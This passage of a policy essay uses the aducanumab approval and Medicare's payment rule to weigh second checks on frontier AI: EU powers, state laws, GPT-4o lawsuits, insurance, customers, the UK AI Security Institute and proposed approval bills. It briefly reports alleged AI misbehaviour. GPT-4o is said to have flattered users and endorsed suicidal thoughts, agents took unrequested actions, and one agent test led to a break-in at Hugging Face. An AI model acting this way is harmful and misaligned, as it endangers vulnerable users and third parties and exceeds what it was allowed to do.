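In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The Alzheimer's Association and other patient groups still wanted approval, because no drug on the market slowed the disease. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid, an argument it had not put to the committee. Three committee members resigned after the approval.

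Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year. The FDA gave the company until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial, as Herder points out, so patients might have taken the drug for nine years before anyone knew whether it helped them.

### Why Medicare could refuse

Most Americans with Alzheimer's are over 65, so Medicare would have paid for most of the treatment. In April 2022 it decided to pay for aducanumab only for patients in a randomised trial. The same rule applied to every drug of that type with only accelerated approval. If such a drug won regular approval, Medicare would pay for it more widely, as long as doctors recorded how patients fared.

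The law required the FDA to judge whether removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, but it required Medicare to judge whether the treatment was "reasonable and necessary" for the people it insures. If a million people had taken aducanumab at its first price, it would have cost $56 billion a year, of which Medicare would normally pay four-fifths. Medicare had already raised its standard monthly premium for 2022 by $21.60 and attributed about half of the rise to the possible cost of the drug, so its decision could also affect the premiums of millions of people who would never take it.

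Medicare and the FDA belong to the same government department, so Medicare was not fully independent. It also did not have better evidence. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee reviewed the same two trials and recommended refusal in December 2021, partly because nobody had shown that removing amyloid helped patients. Officials with other duties and no earlier commitment to the drug reached a different conclusion from the FDA's, using much the same data.

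Several large hospitals also refused to give aducanumab, and many neurologists doubted that it worked. Biogen sold only about $3 million worth of the drug in 2021, before Medicare's payment rule was final. It halved the price, withdrew its European application in April 2022 and gave up the drug in January 2024, saying it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments. Few people had taken the drug, but Biogen ended the confirmatory trial when it gave up the drug, so nobody found out whether it worked.

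### The people who could not join a trial

Patient groups objected that the rule shut out people who lived far from a research hospital or had another illness that kept them out of trials. Someone rich enough could still buy the drug. Drug companies added that Medicare was second-guessing the FDA.

The complaint about access is weak for aducanumab, because the people who couldn't get it may have avoided a risk of brain swelling without losing any benefit. It is stronger for lecanemab, a later drug of the same type. By November 2022, a large trial had found that lecanemab slowed decline by 27%. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023 and regular approval in July, and Medicare began paying for it widely only after the regular approval. Medicare's rule, which was prompted by aducanumab, had delayed access to a more effective drug by six months.

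Patients' demands changed Medicare's coverage terms. After receiving about 10,000 comments on its draft, Medicare dropped a requirement that the trials take place in hospitals and added the wider coverage for drugs with regular approval. It kept the trial requirement for drugs whose benefit was still unconfirmed.

Medicare had an unusually strong reason to act because the drug was expensive and most of the patients were old. Herder proposes a permanent second check, a body independent of both the FDA and industry that would design confirmatory studies and decide which drugs had shown enough benefit to stay on sale. He illustrates the need for one with gemtuzumab, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2000. The agency let the company design the follow-up trial, which did not begin until 2004. The trial found no benefit, and the treatment killed some participants. Pfizer withdrew the drug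 in 2010, and in 2017 the FDA approved a lower dose that did prolong survival.

### Who could play Medicare's part for AI

A possible second check can be judged partly by whether the people running it answer to someone other than the first decision-makers, whether they see different evidence, and whether they can act before harm spreads. Medicare did not need different evidence because the main trial results were public. Relying on the same evidence will work less well for AI, where the developer holds most of it.

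| Possible check | Answers to | Evidence it sees | Action before harm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | European officials | Developers' reports, and officials' own tests if they run them | Possible, but no approval needed before launch |
| State law | State officials | Mostly developers' reports | Unlikely |
| Courts | Judges and juries | Internal documents, users' conversations | Rare |
| Insurers | Their own shareholders | Whatever a developer must show to get cover | Possible, if the developer needs cover |
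| Large customers | Their own managers and owners | Their own trials of the model | Yes, but mainly for themselves |
| UK AI Security Institute | British ministers | Its own tests | It can warn but not block |

The European Union has the strongest legal power over a finished model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, and its powers cover only the European market.

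American state laws do less. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives officials a licence to grant or refuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the bills behind them as part of a shift towards transparency and away from liability. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is forming in the United States and abroad around published safety frameworks. That makes compliance easier, but it also means officials in several places may read the same document by the same developer.

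### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In a similar case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, a judge had let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

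Other families and users also sued. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases in San Francisco, the National Law Review reports. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raines' suit. The plaintiffs say that GPT-4o reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed its release without testing the effects of its flattery. The Raines allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day. If that is true, competition shortened the tests. Users are now among those asking for better tests, though other users of the same model signed the petition to keep it.

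Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also say that it moved from one release to the next with too little testing. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

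Courts can make a developer hand over internal messages and test results that no customer or regulator has seen. A suit can also lead a developer to change a product before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, though it also faced other pressure. But courts generally act after someone has been hurt. The California court coordinated the GPT-4o cases in the same month that OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT.

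Plaintiffs must also connect the harm to the developer's conduct, which is especially hard when a user harms someone else. A woman is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The attorneys general have a different problem, because a case about false safety claims gives a developer a reason to claim less, which it can do without testing more.

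New European rules are due to make suing easier from 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the software was defective but not that the developer was careless.

### What a developer cannot pay for

Even a perfect court could not make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model three months early, but doing so has a one-in-100 chance of causing an accident that costs other people $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is $1 billion and releasing early is still profitable. If victims could prove their case only half the time, its expected liability would fall to $500 million.

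Insurance can make a developer pay some of that cost in advance. An insurer covering the first $20 billion of damage would need to charge at least $200 million for a one-in-100 risk, but only $20 million for a one-in-1,000 risk. A developer that could prove its model posed the lower risk would save $180 million, and the insurer would have its own reason to check the proof. Nineteenth-century insurers likewise sent inspectors to the steam boilers they covered.

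Boiler insurers had many explosions to learn from, but nobody has comparable data on frontier models. Some insurers have responded by avoiding the risk. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to buy insurance, so a company that dislikes an insurer's conditions can go without.

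Large customers resemble Medicare more closely, because they decide whether to pay for the product itself. A bank or government department can refuse a new model until its own staff have tested it. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, found the flaw in Fable 5 that led to the export controls. But Medicare would have bought most of the aducanumab sold, whereas no single customer buys most of a developer's output, so a customer that waits protects mainly itself. Customers may also want fewer safeguards, because filters that interrupt harmless programming slow their work.

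### The American request to see models first

The UK AI Security Institute is the nearest thing to a second government tester. Leading developers have voluntarily let it examine their models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5.1 model only to certain American organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

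The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and added, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

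Giving one government access a few days before others could be reasonable if a model can find flaws in that government's computers. But the official set no limit on how long the British would wait, and a tester who gets the model after launch cannot influence the launch. None of the reports suggests that users had asked for this.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the next day that he was "very confident" of testing the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the institute is the best-funded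 government body that regularly tests frontier models, and has caught AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for.

The institute therefore has the skill and independence to find what others miss. But American officials and companies can refuse it access, whereas neither Biogen nor the FDA could stop Medicare from withholding payment. Britain could reduce this weakness by making testing a legal condition of selling a model there, but developers might then launch there later or not at all.

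Private auditors have a different weakness. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If each developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has the same reason as today's outside testers to stay on good terms with the developer.

### Proposals for approval by law

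Several authors would go further and forbid release without a regulator's permission. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes such a scheme, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. The scheme would cover any model whose planned training computation exceeded a set amount.

The developer would need permission before training began. It would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would grow and show that its security was adequate. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the developer would get a document stating how it could use and sell the model, and what monitoring had to continue.

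This order has an advantage over deciding at the end because both sides would agree on the tests before anyone saw the results, and the regulator could act while the model was still inside the company. Salvador admits that a developer might use a model internally without permission, and that a limit based on computation may apply to safe models.

Hashim and colleagues compare the three serious bills that Congress had before it by December 2026. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

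| Bill | Who would test | Main condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The model meets federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government approves the model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would have officials test models before companies used them internally, which addresses the complaint that tests at launch come too late. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the Commerce Department's testing centre require companies to stay within set limits on how fast capabilities grow. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of the Act would take 18 months to take effect,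 and it has only one Republican sponsor.

Any of these laws would mainly strengthen the first check. The regulator that approved aducanumab had full legal power to refuse it. The Commerce Secretary could block a model under the SAFE AI Act, but could presumably also decline to block one. The second check would have to come from elsewhere, so it matters that none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws.

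Earlier versions would have done so. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Great American AI Act, a draft from earlier in the year, was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would have overridden state AI laws. Its successor, the original FRONTIER Act of July, would still have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

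### Objections to an approval law

Critics fear that large companies would capture the regulator. OpenAI publicly favoured licensing in 2023, and an established company may welcome rules that a smaller rival cannot afford to follow. A high threshold would spare most small firms, but a regulator that deals with about five developers could easily come to depend on their knowledge and staff. The FAA, for example, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Salvador praises the FAA because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, but that count excludes these crashes, which happened abroad.

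The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed release requirement would be only as strong as the government centre's capacity to test every frontier model. It suggests that, because there are so few developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The centre would first need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release.

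A harder problem is that nobody agrees on a test that shows a model is safe. Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell think a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly (*An FDA for AI?*, 2024). A regulator would struggle to define the product, because developers keep changing models and other companies build on them. Nobody can put reliable odds on the possible harms, which can spread from one system to another. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval, but they want regulators to learn from other kinds of rules and from better tests first.

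That is good advice about the order of work, but it doesn't justify waiting for a perfect test. Herder notes that the FDA had begun to demand proof of effectiveness several years before Congress required it in 1962. Officials could likewise start by refusing models that fail tests for dangers they can already measure, such as the ability to break into a network. They should say that a pass covers only those dangers, because customers and courts may otherwise treat an official licence as proof of safety.

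An American licence also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights, and nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. A licence can still be useful, depending on how far freely available models trail the best licensed ones. If they trail by six months, holding back a dangerous model gives hospitals and utilities about six months to repair their systems. If the gap is two weeks, the delay achieves little, and the regulator would do better to help defenders. Officials would have to keep measuring the gap, since the rule could stop being useful if it shrank.
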